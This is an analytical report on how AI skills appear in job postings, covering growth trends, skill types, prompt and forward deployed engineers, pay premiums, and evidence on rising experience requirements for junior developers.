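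The Consortium also reports that 85 percent of entry-level postings ask for the use of AI tools, a figure that could be misread in a similar way. According to a note, it covers only postings that already include AI skills, but the appendix defines it as a share of all entry-level postings. If the note is right, and a fifth of entry-level postings include AI skills, only 17 percent of all entry-level postings ask for AI tools.

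### The trend since 2019

Combining figures from different sources would give a misleading trend. Lightcast's 13 percent in 2025 followed by Indeed's 47 percent in April 2026 would suggest a surge in demand, but much of the difference comes from the sources' definitions. A series that uses the same method throughout is a better guide to the trend, even if its exact percentages are debatable.

Indeed's data on the share of US job postings that mention AI goes back to 2019. The share rose from mid-2020 to early 2022, mainly because employers wanted people for machine learning and statistical modeling. It fell when hiring for those jobs declined, then began rising again in mid-2023 as employers started asking for generative AI skills. It reached 4.2 percent in December 2025, nearly 5 percent at the end of February 2026 (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026), and 5.4 percent in April.

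The share of tech postings that mention AI has grown faster than the number, because other postings have declined. At the end of 2025, tech postings that mentioned AI were about 45 percent above their February 2020 level, while all tech postings were 34 percent below it. If the share had been 10 percent in February 2020, it would have risen to 22 percent, compared with 14.5 percent if total tech postings had held steady. Across all occupations, the number of postings mentioning AI had more than doubled since February 2020 but was below its early 2022 peak, even though their share of all postings was at a record high.

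In Lightcast's data, the share of postings requiring AI skills also rose from 2024 to 2025 in every sector in the AI Index. It rose from 7.8 to 13.2 percent in the information sector, from 4.4 to 6.5 percent in professional, scientific and technical services, and from 3.3 to 5.3 percent in finance and insurance.

The AI Index's list of skills changes every year, and Lightcast revises its older counts, so figures from different editions aren't directly comparable. Even within one edition, an up-to-date list may exaggerate growth somewhat, because it includes terms such as "agentic AI", which employers hardly used before 2024, and may miss older terms that have become less common. Stanford HAI says, however, that the year-to-year trends have stayed consistent with its earlier analyses.

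AI skills are also appearing in a growing share of Australian job advertisements. Advertisements on the job site SEEK that mentioned AI skills rose 72.6 percent in the year to October 2026, while all advertisements fell 6.4 percent, according to Dynamic Business' *What SEEK's new jobs data reveals about which roles AI is taking*. The share mentioning AI skills therefore rose by about 84 percent. The share can still be small after such fast growth. Dynamic Business' *Show your work(flow)* reports that AI-related postings on the platform of Employment Hero, an employment software company, rose 608 percent in a year but still made up only 1.1 percent of new listings.

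The upward trend is fairly certain, because two US series with different sources and methods both rose in 2025, and Indeed's kept rising in early 2026. It is less clear how much of the increase comes from employers who require AI skills, because growing use of AI boilerplate would raise Indeed's series and possibly Lightcast's.

### Concentration in technical jobs

Most AI-related job postings are for technical jobs, in both rich and poorer countries. Hilman and Koltai (2026), in *Occupational Convergence or Divergence*, collected AI-related postings from LinkedIn, Indeed and Glassdoor between December 2025 and May 2026. They covered Brazil, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, the Netherlands, Singapore, South Africa, Britain and the United States, and used a language model to assign each posting to an occupation. In every country, roughly 75 to 85 percent of the postings were for scientific,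 engineering, computing and other technical occupations, with the highest share in India. Management and business jobs made up another 10 to 20 percent, and no other group reached 5 percent.

These percentages show how AI postings are spread across occupations, not how common AI skills are within each one. Hilman and Koltai collected only postings that matched their search terms, so they had no total number of postings to compare them with. Their search also covered data science, data analytics and business intelligence, which probably brought in many technical jobs that involve little AI.

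Indeed's data compare computing jobs with other jobs in two of the ten countries. In the United States in December 2025, AI terms appeared in 45 percent of data and analytics postings and at least 20 percent of software development postings. The share was 15 percent in marketing, 9 percent in human resources and 6 percent in accounting. In India in September 2025, the share was almost 39 percent in data and analytics and 23 percent in software development, The Free Press Journal reported. It was not much lower in insurance, at 18 percent, or industrial engineering, at 17 percent.

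The share of US job postings that mention AI is growing quickly from a low base in some nontechnical fields. During 2025, it doubled in human resources, from 4.4 to 8.8 percent, and rose from 8.4 to 14.9 percent in marketing. The share for all jobs stays low because data and software jobs are only a small part of all postings.

The share of job postings that ask for AI skills varies more between countries than the kinds of jobs those postings are for. By Lightcast's measure, 4.7 percent of postings in Singapore listed an AI skill in 2025, compared with 2.6 percent in the United States, 1.9 percent in Britain and 1.1 percent in Germany. Hilman and Koltai found that about three quarters or more of AI-related postings in each of the four countries were for technical jobs.

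## Which AI skills are employers naming, and are they new jobs?

In 2021, employers who asked for AI skills usually wanted someone to build and train models. An advertisement might have asked for "two years with PyTorch or TensorFlow", both code libraries for that work. In 2026, a typical line, invented here as an example, might be "You will build RAG pipelines and agents, write evals and use a coding agent every day."

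| Term | What the skill involves | Building or using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | Training a model on data so that it can make predictions | Building |
| Large language models (LLMs) | Working with models that have learned from huge amounts of text and can write text or code | Either |
| Prompt and context engineering | Writing instructions for a model and choosing the background information it needs | Either |
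| Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) | Giving a model documents to answer from, such as a company's manuals | Building |
| Agent orchestration | Deciding what AI agents may do, in what order, and when a person must approve | Either |
| Evaluation ("evals") | Defining what a good result looks like and measuring how often the system produces one | Building |
| Machine learning operations (MLOps) | Keeping models running reliably once people depend on them | Building |
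| AI security | Protecting AI systems from attack, for example by attacking them first to find weaknesses | Building |
| AI-assisted development | Writing software with a coding assistant or agent and checking the result | Using |

Although generative AI has driven the growth in Indeed Hiring Lab's count of AI mentions since mid-2023, employers kept asking for older AI skills. In *Prompt Engineer*, Vu and Oppenlaender (2025) extracted skills from LinkedIn postings for data analysts, data engineers, data scientists and machine learning engineers in April 2025. "Machine learning" came up 4,268 times, PyTorch 1,851 times and TensorFlow 1,820 times, compared with 551 for "generative AI" and 285 for "prompt engineering". These counts treat different wordings as different skills, so only the rough proportions are informative. They also cover data jobs, where machine learning has always mattered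 more than in ordinary software development.

AI-assisted development is harder to find in advertisements, because an employer may ask only for "experience with AI tools" or take it for granted. Developers in *Understanding LLM Usage Among Early-Career Software Engineers in Practice* (2026) describe it in more detail. The AI skills they named included writing prompts and supplying context (30 mentions) and checking the model's output (27). They also named programming, debugging, testing and software architecture, and generally thought that using a language model well depends on knowing how to build software without one.

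### AI skills in cybersecurity postings

Across the G7 countries, an average of 28.5 percent of cybersecurity postings required AI skills between October 2025 and March 2026, up from 14.2 percent a year earlier. These figures come from Cisco's *AI Agents and the Impact on Cybersecurity*, published in August 2026 by the AI Workforce Consortium, which also produced the 78 percent figure for job roles.

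The Consortium's report and news coverage such as *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026) describe AI skills as "required", which is probably too strong. The percentages come from a keyword search that follows the method of Indeed's AI Tracker, which counts any mention of AI. A security company might mention AI because its product uses it or because attackers do. Ontario's disclosure rule took effect halfway through the later period and may have added a few Canadian postings, but it can't explain most of the rise because the share had already passed 25 percent in August 2025.

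Total cybersecurity postings grew 9.5 percent over the same year, so the share mentioning AI didn't rise merely because other postings disappeared. For every 100 postings in the earlier period, there were about 110 a year later. Postings that mentioned AI more than doubled, from about 14 to 31, while the rest fell about 9 percent, from 86 to 78. Some of the AI postings may be for the same jobs as before, with a line about AI added.

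The Consortium calls five recurring skills an emerging "baseline" for common security jobs, but its percentages cover only postings tagged as involving AI agents. Of those postings, 55 percent listed Python, 46 percent prompt and context engineering, 42 percent AI security, 38 percent agent orchestration and 34 percent MLOps. Retrieval came next, at 29 percent, and 24 percent listed model governance and evaluation. If a tenth of all cybersecurity postings involved agents, agent postings that listed prompt engineering would make up less than 5 percent of the total. Python, the most common of the five skills, is a general programming language that security staff used long before ChatGPT.

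Much of the change is happening within existing jobs. A security operations analyst monitors a company's networks and investigates alerts. The Consortium expects AI agents to take over much of the routine sorting of alerts, while the analyst supervises them and checks their conclusions. To do that, the analyst still needs to understand networks and be able to read network traffic.

Some job titles seem to be new. The Consortium describes an "AI forensics expert", who investigates AI systems after they fail or cause harm, but it found only 197 postings for forensics jobs with AI skills in the year to March 2026. The security training company SANS reports that among organizations adding roles, 34 percent had filled positions for AI security specialists and 30 percent for AI governance analysts. These percentages count employers, not jobs, so an organization that hired one specialist counts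 the same as one that hired fifty.

### Prompt engineers

After ChatGPT's release, some employers began advertising for prompt engineers, whose main work is getting good results from language models. To see how common the job had become, Vu and Oppenlaender searched LinkedIn in 60 countries on April 7, 2025, for that exact title and the four data titles mentioned above. After removing duplicates, they report 20,662 postings, of which 72, or about 0.35 percent, were for prompt engineers. Their figures for the five titles add up to 22,608, but the share is about a third of 1 percent with either total.

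Vu and Oppenlaender argue that conditions in April 2025 were about as good for full-time prompt writers as they would ever be. Language models were in everyday use, but people still wrote most prompts by hand. Agents that write and improve their own prompts became widespread only later that year. If few employers wanted a full-time prompt writer then, even fewer probably do now, although Vu and Oppenlaender have no later data to confirm this.

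The 72 postings asked for technical skills as well as good writing. "Prompt engineering" came up 47 times, Python 33 times, large language models 22 times and natural language processing, the older field of making computers handle text, 16 times. Machine learning and AI made up 22.8 percent of technical skill mentions, slightly more than the 21.6 percent for machine learning engineers. Among personal skills, communication and teamwork each accounted for 21.9 percent of mentions, and problem-solving for 15.8 percent. These percentages are shares of skill mentions, so more than 21.9 percent of the postings may have asked for communication.

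Vu and Oppenlaender conclude that prompt engineers have a distinct set of skills, but their evidence is weak. Their statistical test shows that the five jobs differ. Data analysts and machine learning engineers differ so much that the test would show this even if prompt engineers were identical to one of the other four. The clearest difference is in a group of skills made up largely of prompt engineering itself, as one would expect in advertisements for prompt engineers.

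Their other conclusion, that prompting is a skill used in many jobs rather than a profession, has better support. The 285 mentions of prompt engineering in postings for the four data jobs are six times the number in postings for prompt engineers. But the search left out "AI engineer", a title that employers use for several kinds of work, and some prompt engineering work may have gone to people with that title.

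### Do AI workers form an occupation?

Job titles can appear and disappear without much change in the work, so they are a poor test of whether a new occupation exists. In *NLP Occupational Emergence Analysis*, Nordfors (2026) instead tests whether people share a working vocabulary and also resemble each other in the rest of their skills. The tests use samples from 8.2 million US résumés written between August 2022 and January 2026 with tools from BOLD, an online résumé company. Because the evidence comes from résumés, it is about workers rather than what employers ask for.

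The vocabulary test checks whether terms form a distinct vocabulary by counting the pairs that appear together on résumés more often than chance would produce. Nordfors's 22 AI terms, which include "LLM", "RAG" and "OpenAI", make 231 possible pairs. In December 2023, 39 of these pairs passed the test, and a month later 89 did. By the second half of 2025, 86 percent of the AI pairs passed, compared with 41 percent of pairs among all the technology terms in the study.

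The people test compares whole résumés. In the second half of 2025, two résumés that mentioned AI were 3.12 times as likely to be similar as two résumés from the whole comparison sample. When Nordfors deleted the AI terms and compared the same résumés again, the ratio fell to 0.98, so they were no more alike than average. For late 2022, the same deletion left a ratio of 2.08, because the people who mentioned AI then tended to share a background in machine learning and data science. After ChatGPT's release, business analysts, project managers and marketers added AI to their résumés too.

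People who used the more technical tools were a real community for longer. With the AI terms deleted, their ratio peaked at 2.31 in the first half of 2023, when the sample included 280 of them. By late 2025 it included 1,686, and their ratio had fallen to 0.97. Over the same period, AI terms increasingly appeared alongside terms from DevOps, the work of releasing and running software. Nordfors concludes that AI is spreading through existing occupations and has not become a separate occupation.

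The conclusion is plausible, but the test may be too strict. Nordfors reports the deletion test only for AI. Web developers might also stop looking alike if "React", "CSS" and other terms specific to their work were deleted. In a simpler comparison of seven technology groups, with no terms deleted, web developers were the only group that clearly passed. The results for DevOps and business intelligence, both well-established fields, were inconclusive. AI workers scored slightly below average similarity, but this is weak evidence against a new field when most established fields don't pass the test either. Nordfors also thinks an official "AI Engineer" category could help an occupation form by giving people with these skills a shared identity.

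### Forward deployed engineers

Postings for forward deployed engineers grew rapidly in India just after Nordfors's data end. These engineers work with a customer's staff, often inside the customer's organization, to build AI systems for the customer's problems and connect those systems to the software already in use. IANS's *India's 'Forward Deployed Engineer' job postings surge 19-fold* (2026) reports Indeed's finding that Indian postings for the role were 1,807 percent higher in June 2026 than a year earlier, with growth accelerating from March.

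The published figures don't include the number of postings, so a 19-fold rise could mean going from 10 to 190 or from 1,000 to 19,000. The starting number was probably small, because the title was still unfamiliar. The managing director of Indeed India called it new "for many people", and professionals on the job site Glassdoor were asking how it differed from ordinary software engineering.

The growth also slowed quickly. Postings were nearly 16 times their year-earlier level in July and a little over six times in August. If the 2025 level was steady, postings fell by about two thirds between June and August 2026. If employers were already using the title more over the summer of 2025, the fall was smaller. It is too early to accept the view, reported by IANS, that this hiring is more than a short-term response to the AI boom.

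Agnihotri (2026), in *AI Hiring Boom Pushes FDE Jobs Higher, but Questions Remain*, points out that the figures don't show how many people firms hired, whether a few companies account for most of the postings, or how many of the jobs are new. A firm that used to advertise for an implementation consultant could use the newer title for much the same work. Employers ask for Python or Java, data engineering, cloud services and full-stack development (building both the visible part of an application and the systems behind it), all of which come from established jobs. They also ask for experience with retrieval and AI agents, which is newer. The role may therefore be a new combination of mostly established skills.

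### Do employers pay more for AI skills?

Job postings that ask for AI skills offer higher salaries. The best recent evidence is *Pay and Beyond* (Castaneda, Bone and Stephany, 2025; updated October 2026), which uses a sample of ten million US postings for all kinds of jobs from 2018 to 2025. It counts a posting as an AI job if the posting names at least one of 279 AI skills. By the end of 2025, AI jobs offered almost 30 percent more than other jobs in the same industry and state that asked for similar education and experience. Before late 2022, the difference was roughly 15 to 20 percent.

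Only about 36 percent of the postings gave a salary, though the share was almost the same for AI jobs and others. A larger problem is that the listed controls for the pay estimate don't include occupation. Suppose a software company in California advertises for a machine learning engineer and a human resources specialist, and asks for a degree and five years' experience for both jobs. The engineer's higher salary would count toward the AI premium, even though engineers earned more than human resources staff before either job involved AI.

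The employer and the city can also make the premium for AI skills look larger than it is. At the end of 2025, around 7 percent of postings from S&P 500 companies listed AI skills, compared with about 3 percent from other firms. If those companies pay more for every kind of job, some of their higher pay will look like a reward for AI skills. Size alone can't explain the premium, because Castaneda and colleagues also found one of close to 30 percent among small and medium-sized firms. But firms of the same size can pay very differently. Controlling for the state also misses pay differences within it, such as between San Francisco and Fresno.

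Seniority can skew pay comparisons, especially in software, where 69.3 percent of Indeed postings in early 2026 were for senior roles, compared with about 14 percent of all US postings, according to Indeed Hiring Lab. Suppose every employer pays $120,000 for a mid-level developer and $170,000 for a senior one, with or without AI skills. If 30 percent of ordinary postings and 70 percent of AI postings are senior, the average salary is $135,000 in ordinary postings and $155,000 in AI postings. The AI average is about 15 percent higher even though no employer pays extra for AI skills.

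In their cybersecurity study, Cisco and its partners found that the median salary in US postings asking for AI skills was 14.9 percent above the median for all cybersecurity postings. They concluded that "the premium is real", but they did not adjust for seniority, employer or city, so the difference could come entirely from the kinds of jobs that mention AI.

Studies that compare more similar jobs suggest that some pay premium remains. Castaneda and colleagues cite Alekseeva and colleagues, who found higher pay for AI skills within the same firm and within the same job title. They also cite British research by Garcia-Lazaro and colleagues, who estimated a premium of around 9 percent for AI and cybersecurity skills. These estimates don't show how much more an ordinary developer could earn by learning to use a coding agent, because they combine skills in using AI with scarcer skills in building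 it or with other technical skills.

*AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked recruiters about generated CVs that varied in whether and how they presented AI skills. Because the researchers controlled what the CVs contained, they could separate the effect of AI skills from that of a stronger career. Recruiters valued the skills most for technical jobs. For software engineers, the chance of an interview reached 72 percent when the CV listed AI skills with an online certificate, though certificates generally added little to claiming the skills alone. The experiment measured interest in interviewing a candidate, but not the salary an employer would offer.

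## Are employers asking for more experience, and what do they want from juniors?

US tech employers have been asking for more experience since 2022. According to Indeed Hiring Lab's *Experience Requirements Have Tightened Amid the Tech Hiring Freeze* (2025), 42 percent of tech postings specified at least five years of experience in the second quarter of 2025, up from 37 percent three years earlier. Postings specifying two to four years became less common. In early 2025, postings with junior and standard titles were 34 percent below their pre-pandemic level, compared with 19 percent for those with senior and manager titles.

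Leading technology companies in South Korea have stopped recruiting new software engineers in large groups and now hire experienced people as needed. *Who Will Become the Next Senior?* (2026) reports that IT postings there fell 43 percent between 2023 and 2024, and that entry-level positions made up only 4.4 percent of postings.

Fortune (2026) calls the trend "experience creep" and suggests that weak tech hiring lets employers get experienced people for entry-level pay. That explanation doesn't involve AI. Westby and colleagues' study of US developer postings is the most detailed attempt to connect the trend with generative AI.

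### Junior postings before and after ChatGPT

Westby and colleagues compare junior postings (three years of experience or fewer) with senior ones in the 12 months before ChatGPT's release and the 12 months from November 2022 to October 2023. They sort Lightcast's postings into cells, each covering one job title, metropolitan area, month and level of experience. One cell might hold the junior postings for "Java developer" in Chicago in May 2023. They exclude combinations of title, area and month with fewer than five postings, which leaves 575,397 postings in 54,456 cells.

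They then estimate this equation:

ln(V) = α + δ × Junior + θ × (Post × Junior) + μ + γ + X + ε

V is the number of postings in a cell. "Junior" equals 1 for junior cells and 0 for senior ones, and "Post" equals 1 from November 2022 onward. α sets the starting level, and δ is the usual gap between junior and senior postings. μ accounts for anything that affected both groups in a given month, such as a general hiring freeze, and γ accounts for lasting differences between metropolitan areas. X stands for the size of the area, the size of the firms and the mix of industries before ChatGPT, and ε is the remaining unexplained variation. The result of interest is θ, the change in the junior-senior gap after ChatGPT's release.

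In the simplest version of the equation, junior postings fell about 14 percent relative to senior ones, with a margin of error from roughly 9 to 18 percent. This figure comes from θ, which is −0.151. Because the equation uses logarithms, θ converts to a ratio of e^−0.151, or 0.86, which is a 14 percent drop. Four other versions give 14 or 15 percent.

This relative loss came on top of a much larger fall in postings for both groups. Between October 2022 and October 2023, postings in the sample fell 58 percent, from 45,473 to 18,923. The five-posting minimum exaggerates that fall, because more combinations drop out as hiring shrinks. Even so, someone looking for a first developer job in late 2023 probably lost more from the general slump than from employers' shift toward seniors.

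Westby and colleagues also estimate the gap for each month relative to October 2022. The estimates are close to zero before ChatGPT's release and stay below zero afterward, which they take as evidence of a sudden shift. But they write that junior postings had been falling relative to senior ones since mid-2022 in every industry they discuss, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden shift in November.

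Another difficulty is that many employers don't state any years of experience. The paper's appendix gives the shares for three Octobers:

| Experience the posting asks for | October 2021 | October 2022 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years or fewer | 20.9% | 20.2% | 14.5% |
| Four years or more | 47.8% | 49.6% | 50.9% |
| None stated | 31.2% | 30.2% | 34.6% |

The junior share barely moved in the year before ChatGPT, then dropped by almost 6 percentage points in the year after. The senior share rose slightly faster before ChatGPT than after it. Most of the drop in the junior share was matched by a rise in postings that state no years of experience. A company that deletes "one to two years' experience" from its advertisement reduces the junior count, even if it hires the same person. Employers in other fields were also deleting experience requirements. HR Dive reported in May 2024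 that less than a third of all US postings on Indeed stated years of experience, down from 40 percent in April 2022.

The October figures may overstate this problem because they cover only single months. A regression in the same appendix covers more of the period. It shows the share with no stated experience falling by 1.5 points and the senior share rising by 4.1 points.

Westby and colleagues found much the same shift toward seniors when they used a model to estimate the years of experience missing from some postings. The model was right on 74 percent of postings where they knew the answer, but its estimates are weaker evidence than they seem because its inputs included the month and year of the posting. It was trained on postings in which juniors became rarer after ChatGPT, so it may have labeled later postings as senior partly because of their date.

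### Other computing jobs, mechanical engineers and large firms

Relative to senior postings, junior postings fell 11 to 13 percent more for developers than in all other computer and mathematical occupations. This gap is consistent with ChatGPT's ability to write code being the reason, whereas an equal decline throughout computing might have pointed to another cause.

In the same regression, junior postings in the other occupations also fell relative to senior ones, by about 14 percent, which is less than in software. AI could have contributed to this shared decline too, since the other occupations include data scientists and web designers, and AI can do part of their work.

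The size of the effect in software is less certain than the narrow range of estimates suggests. The main regression shows junior developer postings falling 14 percent relative to senior ones, but adding the shared decline to the extra decline in software gives a fall of about 25 percent. Westby and colleagues don't explain the difference.

They also look at mechanical engineers, who have similar education and pay but do more hands-on work that a language model can't take over. Junior postings for mechanical engineers show no clear break around November 2022. However, the monthly estimates vary a lot, and the researchers give no average effect or margin of error for the period, so the results don't rule out a fall of several percent.

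In the fifth of firms with the most postings before ChatGPT, junior developer postings fell about 20 percent relative to senior ones, compared with 13 percent at other firms. Westby and colleagues suggest that large firms had more money and staff to experiment with AI and reorganize their teams. However, the middle fifth of firms also had a clear drop, while the next fifth up had almost none, so the effect doesn't increase steadily with size. Large technology companies also made heavy layoffs in early 2023, so they had other reasons to stop hiring beginners.

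The results by industry are harder to explain with AI. Junior postings fell sharply in relative terms in software companies and professional services, as expected, but the largest estimated fall was in hotels and restaurants. Westby and colleagues point out that these businesses had rapidly expanded their use of software during the pandemic. If so, a return to normal hiring after the boom would explain the drop at least as well as ChatGPT. Results for industries with few developer postings are also less reliable, because these industries contribute only 198 cells in total.

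### More years for the same job title

Average required experience can rise because employers ask for more years in the same jobs or because they advertise more senior jobs. Westby and colleagues separate these two causes with a shift-share decomposition, which changes one at a time and recalculates the average.

Here is an invented example with two job titles.

| Job title | Share of postings before | Years required before | Share of postings after | Years required after |
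|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software engineer | 60% | 4 | 50% | 5 |
| Lead software engineer | 40% | 8 | 50% | 8 |
| Average | | 5.6 | | 6.5 |

The average rises by 0.9 years. With the old shares and the new years, it would be 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 8 = 6.2, so the changed requirements alone raise it by 0.6. With the new shares and the old years, it would be 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 8 = 6.0, so the changed mix alone raises it by 0.4. The two effects add up to 1.0 instead of 0.9 because the first calculation applies the software engineers' added year to 60 percent of postings, when only 50 percent are now for that title.

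Average required experience in the data rose from 5.30 years in the third quarter of 2022 to 5.64 a year later, an increase of about four months. Almost all of the increase came from higher requirements within the same job titles, which added roughly 0.35 years, while changes in the mix of titles added 0.01. "Software Engineer" was among the titles with the largest increases.

Westby and colleagues conclude that employers raised the experience required for the same jobs. The decomposition can't quite establish that, because one title can cover very different jobs. Suppose a company advertises for two software engineers, one with a year's experience and one with seven, an average of four. If it drops the first advertisement, the average for "software engineer" rises to seven, although the company hasn't changed its requirements for either job. Deleting only the one-year requirement from that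 advertisement would have the same effect, because the average covers only postings that state a figure.

A change in which companies were hiring could also raise the average, but it probably isn't the whole explanation. The researchers found that among employers that advertised the same title in the same area both before and after ChatGPT's release, the junior share fell from 21.7 percent in October 2022 to 14.7 percent a year later.

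The rise in required years and the fall in junior postings also partly overlap, because an advertisement that changes its requirement from three years to four no longer counts as junior. Suppose employers post 29 junior and 71 senior advertisements, about the split in October 2022 among postings that stated a number of years. If three of the junior ones change from three years to four, the split becomes 26 to 74. Junior postings have then fallen 14 percent relative to senior ones, the same as the main estimate, although no jobs have disappeared. An applicant with three years' experience might apply anyway, and the change might make very little difference to a new graduate, who didn't meet the old requirement either.

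### Which skills employers want from juniors

Westby and colleagues conclude, on weak evidence, that the remaining junior postings shifted toward problem solving, communication and attention to detail, and that AI skills didn't protect junior jobs.

Between October 2022 and October 2024, junior postings asking for at least one AI skill fell 46 percent, from 1,915 to 1,029, and senior ones fell 9 percent, from 4,338 to 3,934. The researchers report falls of 86.1 and 10.3 percent, but these are wrong. They seem to have divided each drop by the final count instead of the starting one.

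The gap between juniors and seniors is still large after this correction, but it doesn't show whether AI skills helped juniors. That would require comparing junior postings that name AI skills with those that don't, and the paper doesn't give a figure for the latter over these two years. In the sample behind the October table, the total number of junior postings fell by about 70 percent in the first year alone. That sample exaggerates the fall, but junior postings that name AI skills may well have fallen less than the rest.

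The analysis also misses most skills in using AI. Its list of 110 AI skills is mostly tools and methods for building AI systems, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow. It includes "Chatbot" and even "Sorting Algorithm", but not ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, prompt engineering or large language models. The count might therefore leave out an employer who wanted a junior to work with a coding assistant.

For other skills, the researchers measured how strongly each of the 100 most common ones was associated with junior postings. They fitted a straight line to the figures for the 13 months from October 2021 to October 2022, extended it to November 2023 and compared the prediction with the actual figure. The paper lists the five largest gains and the five largest losses.

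| Skill | Actual, November 2023 | Predicted | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpersonal communication | 20.85% | 0% | +20.85 |
| Problem solving | 16.66% | 13.09% | +3.57 |
| Programming languages | 18.97% | 16.75% | +2.22 |
| Detail oriented | 25.17% | 23.19% | +1.97 |
| Computer engineering | 23.66% | 21.91% | +1.75 |
| Artificial intelligence | 14.33% | 27.84% | −13.51 |
| Business process | 14.93% | 28.59% | −13.66 |
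| .NET Framework | 11.14% | 25.28% | −14.14 |
| Machine learning | 16.80% | 33.50% | −16.71 |
| Operations | 14.09% | 30.98% | −16.89 |

The paper gives two incompatible descriptions of these percentages. According to the table's note, 20.85 percent of junior postings asked for interpersonal communication. In the method section and the appendix, the figure is instead the junior share of all postings that ask for the skill. For example, if 50 of 100 junior postings and 250 of 400 senior postings ask for problem solving, the figure is 50 percent by the first description and 17 percent (50 of 300) by the second.

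The second description is almost certainly right. Otherwise, machine learning alone would appear in 16.8 percent of junior postings, although only 10.5 to 13.1 percent of all developer postings named any AI skill. A gain therefore does not necessarily mean that a larger share of junior postings ask for a skill. In the example, if the number of senior postings asking for problem solving fell from 250 to 150, the figure would rise from 17 to 25 percent, even though the share of junior postings asking for problem solving would still be half.

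The largest gain, for interpersonal communication, is measured against an unrealistic prediction. The skill's association with junior postings had been weakening before ChatGPT, so extending the trend line predicted that by November 2023 no junior posting would include it, and any that did would have counted as a gain. The prediction for machine learning is also doubtful. Its trend line had been rising, so extending it predicted that a third of all machine learning postings would be junior, far above juniors' share of postings in general.

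Problem solving has the largest of the remaining gains, at 3.57 points, which is notable because juniors' share of all postings was falling. But the figure covers a single month and has no margin of error, and the largest gain among 100 skills will often look impressive by chance. Programming languages and computer engineering were also in the top five, so the results don't suggest that employers lost interest in juniors' technical skills.

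Employers didn't ask for more formal education either. The share of postings requiring a bachelor's degree or higher was 55.1 percent in October 2022 and 54.3 percent a year later.

### When applicants are plentiful

Employers also raise their requirements when good applicants are easy to find. *Upskilling* (Modestino, Shoag and Ballance, 2016) explains why with a simple model in which an employer can either hire the first adequate applicant or wait for a more skilled one. Waiting costs money for as long as the job is empty, so it makes sense only if a skilled person is likely to apply soon.

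In the model, the chance that at least one skilled person applies in a given period is 1 − e^(−x), where x is the average number of skilled applicants per vacancy. If there is one such applicant for every two vacancies, x is 0.5 and the chance is 39 percent. If layoffs then double the number of experienced developers looking for work and companies halve their postings, x rises to 2 and the chance rises to 86 percent. More employers will then ask for experience, even though the work is the same.

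Modestino and colleagues studied 68 million US job postings from around the Great Recession (2007 to 2009). When a state's unemployment rate rose by 1 percentage point, the share of postings asking for four or more years' experience rose by 0.8 points. The relationship also held within the same job title at the same firm. An ordinary slump therefore also raises requirements within job titles, the pattern that Westby and colleagues regard as central to their case about AI.

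Recessions change many things besides the number of applicants, so Modestino and colleagues also studied the return of US troops from Iraq and Afghanistan, which brought hundreds of thousands of veterans into the civilian labor force for reasons unrelated to local business conditions. For example, an earlier draft of *Upskilling* (2015) reports that requirements rose significantly for logisticians, many of whom are veterans, but not for occupational therapy assistants, few of whom are.

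Employers relaxed their requirements when workers became scarcer. Modestino, Shoag and Ballance's *Downskilling* (2016) found that each 1-percentage-point fall in local unemployment between 2010 and 2014 reduced the share of postings asking for five or more years of experience by 0.23 percentage points. The published version of *Upskilling* (2020) attributes only 18 to 25 percent of the earlier increase in requirements, between 2007 and 2010, to the larger number of unemployed workers.

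In *Do Recessions Accelerate Routine-Biased Technological Change?*, Hershbein and Kahn (2016) conclude that the Great Recession pushed firms to reorganize around new technology and the more skilled people who could work with it. They compared metropolitan areas that the recession hit hard with areas that it hit lightly. By 2010, the share of job postings stating an experience requirement had risen 5 percentage points more in the hard-hit areas. In 2015, 85 percent of that difference remained, although unemployment had returned to normal, so they think employers taking advantage of a weak market can't be the main explanation. Firms that raised their requirements had also tended to invest more in computers and other equipment.

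Hershbein and Kahn argue that Modestino and colleagues rely too heavily on a small dip in requirements in 2012. The two teams may disagree partly because they measured different things, since an employer can start stating an experience requirement without asking for many years of experience. If Hershbein and Kahn are right, the tech slump may have given firms a reason to reorganize after 2022, using AI tools such as ChatGPT to do it.

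### How well the comparisons rule out a glut of applicants

Comparing junior with senior developers doesn't rule out this explanation. When experienced people are looking for work, employers replace junior postings with senior ones, which is the change θ measures.

Comparing software with other computing jobs helps isolate ChatGPT's effect only if the supply of applicants changed equally in both, which it probably didn't. Software postings rose further than helpdesk postings during the boom and had further to fall. In the regression comparing the two groups, senior postings also fell about 9 percent more in software. If laid-off developers were more numerous relative to openings than laid-off network or support staff, junior developers' job prospects would have worsened more even without ChatGPT.

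Junior postings for mechanical engineers were steadier, which could be because these engineers are less exposed to AI or because they didn't work in the industry that had just overhired and was cutting staff.

At 0.8 points for each point of unemployment, unemployment would have had to rise by roughly 1.6 points for a glut to explain the 1.3-point increase in the senior share between October 2022 and October 2023. Explaining the 4.1-point increase from the regression would take a rise of about 5 points. National unemployment stayed below 4 percent throughout that year, so the rise would have had to be among developers. After the layoffs of early 2023, a rise of 1.6 points is easy to imagine, but a rise of 5 points is much less so. The 0.8 figure comes from all occupations in an earlier recession, so it may not apply to software.

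In the Great Recession, employers asked for more education as well as more experience. After 2022, software employers asked for more experience, but their demand for degrees stayed flat, which is evidence against the glut explanation. AI could explain the difference if experience in judging code became more valuable and a degree didn't. However, some employers were also dropping degree requirements as a matter of policy, which could have hidden an increase in demand for degrees.

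A better test would compare areas with many unemployed developers to areas with few, or firms that had bought AI tools to firms that hadn't. Raymond and Dillon took the second approach in a study covered in a later section. They found that experienced engineers hired after a firm adopted Copilot had 1.28 more years of potential experience, while junior hires' qualifications didn't change.

### Whether firms had time to react

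The sudden shift that Westby and colleagues describe came very soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The release was on November 30, 2022, but they count all of November as after the release. Employers had often planned and budgeted for the jobs they advertised that winter before anyone outside OpenAI had used ChatGPT.

Iscenko and Curto Millet's *Looking for the Ladder* makes this argument about a study of young workers' employment, but it also applies here. Companies could not build ChatGPT's model into their own software until March 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise, which promised to keep company data private, arrived on August 28 of that year, about two months before the end of the period that Westby and colleagues study. In late 2023, fewer than 10 percent of large US businesses planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months. Iscenko and Curto Millet work for Google, which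 sells AI tools and may prefer a finding that AI isn't to blame, but the dates are public record.

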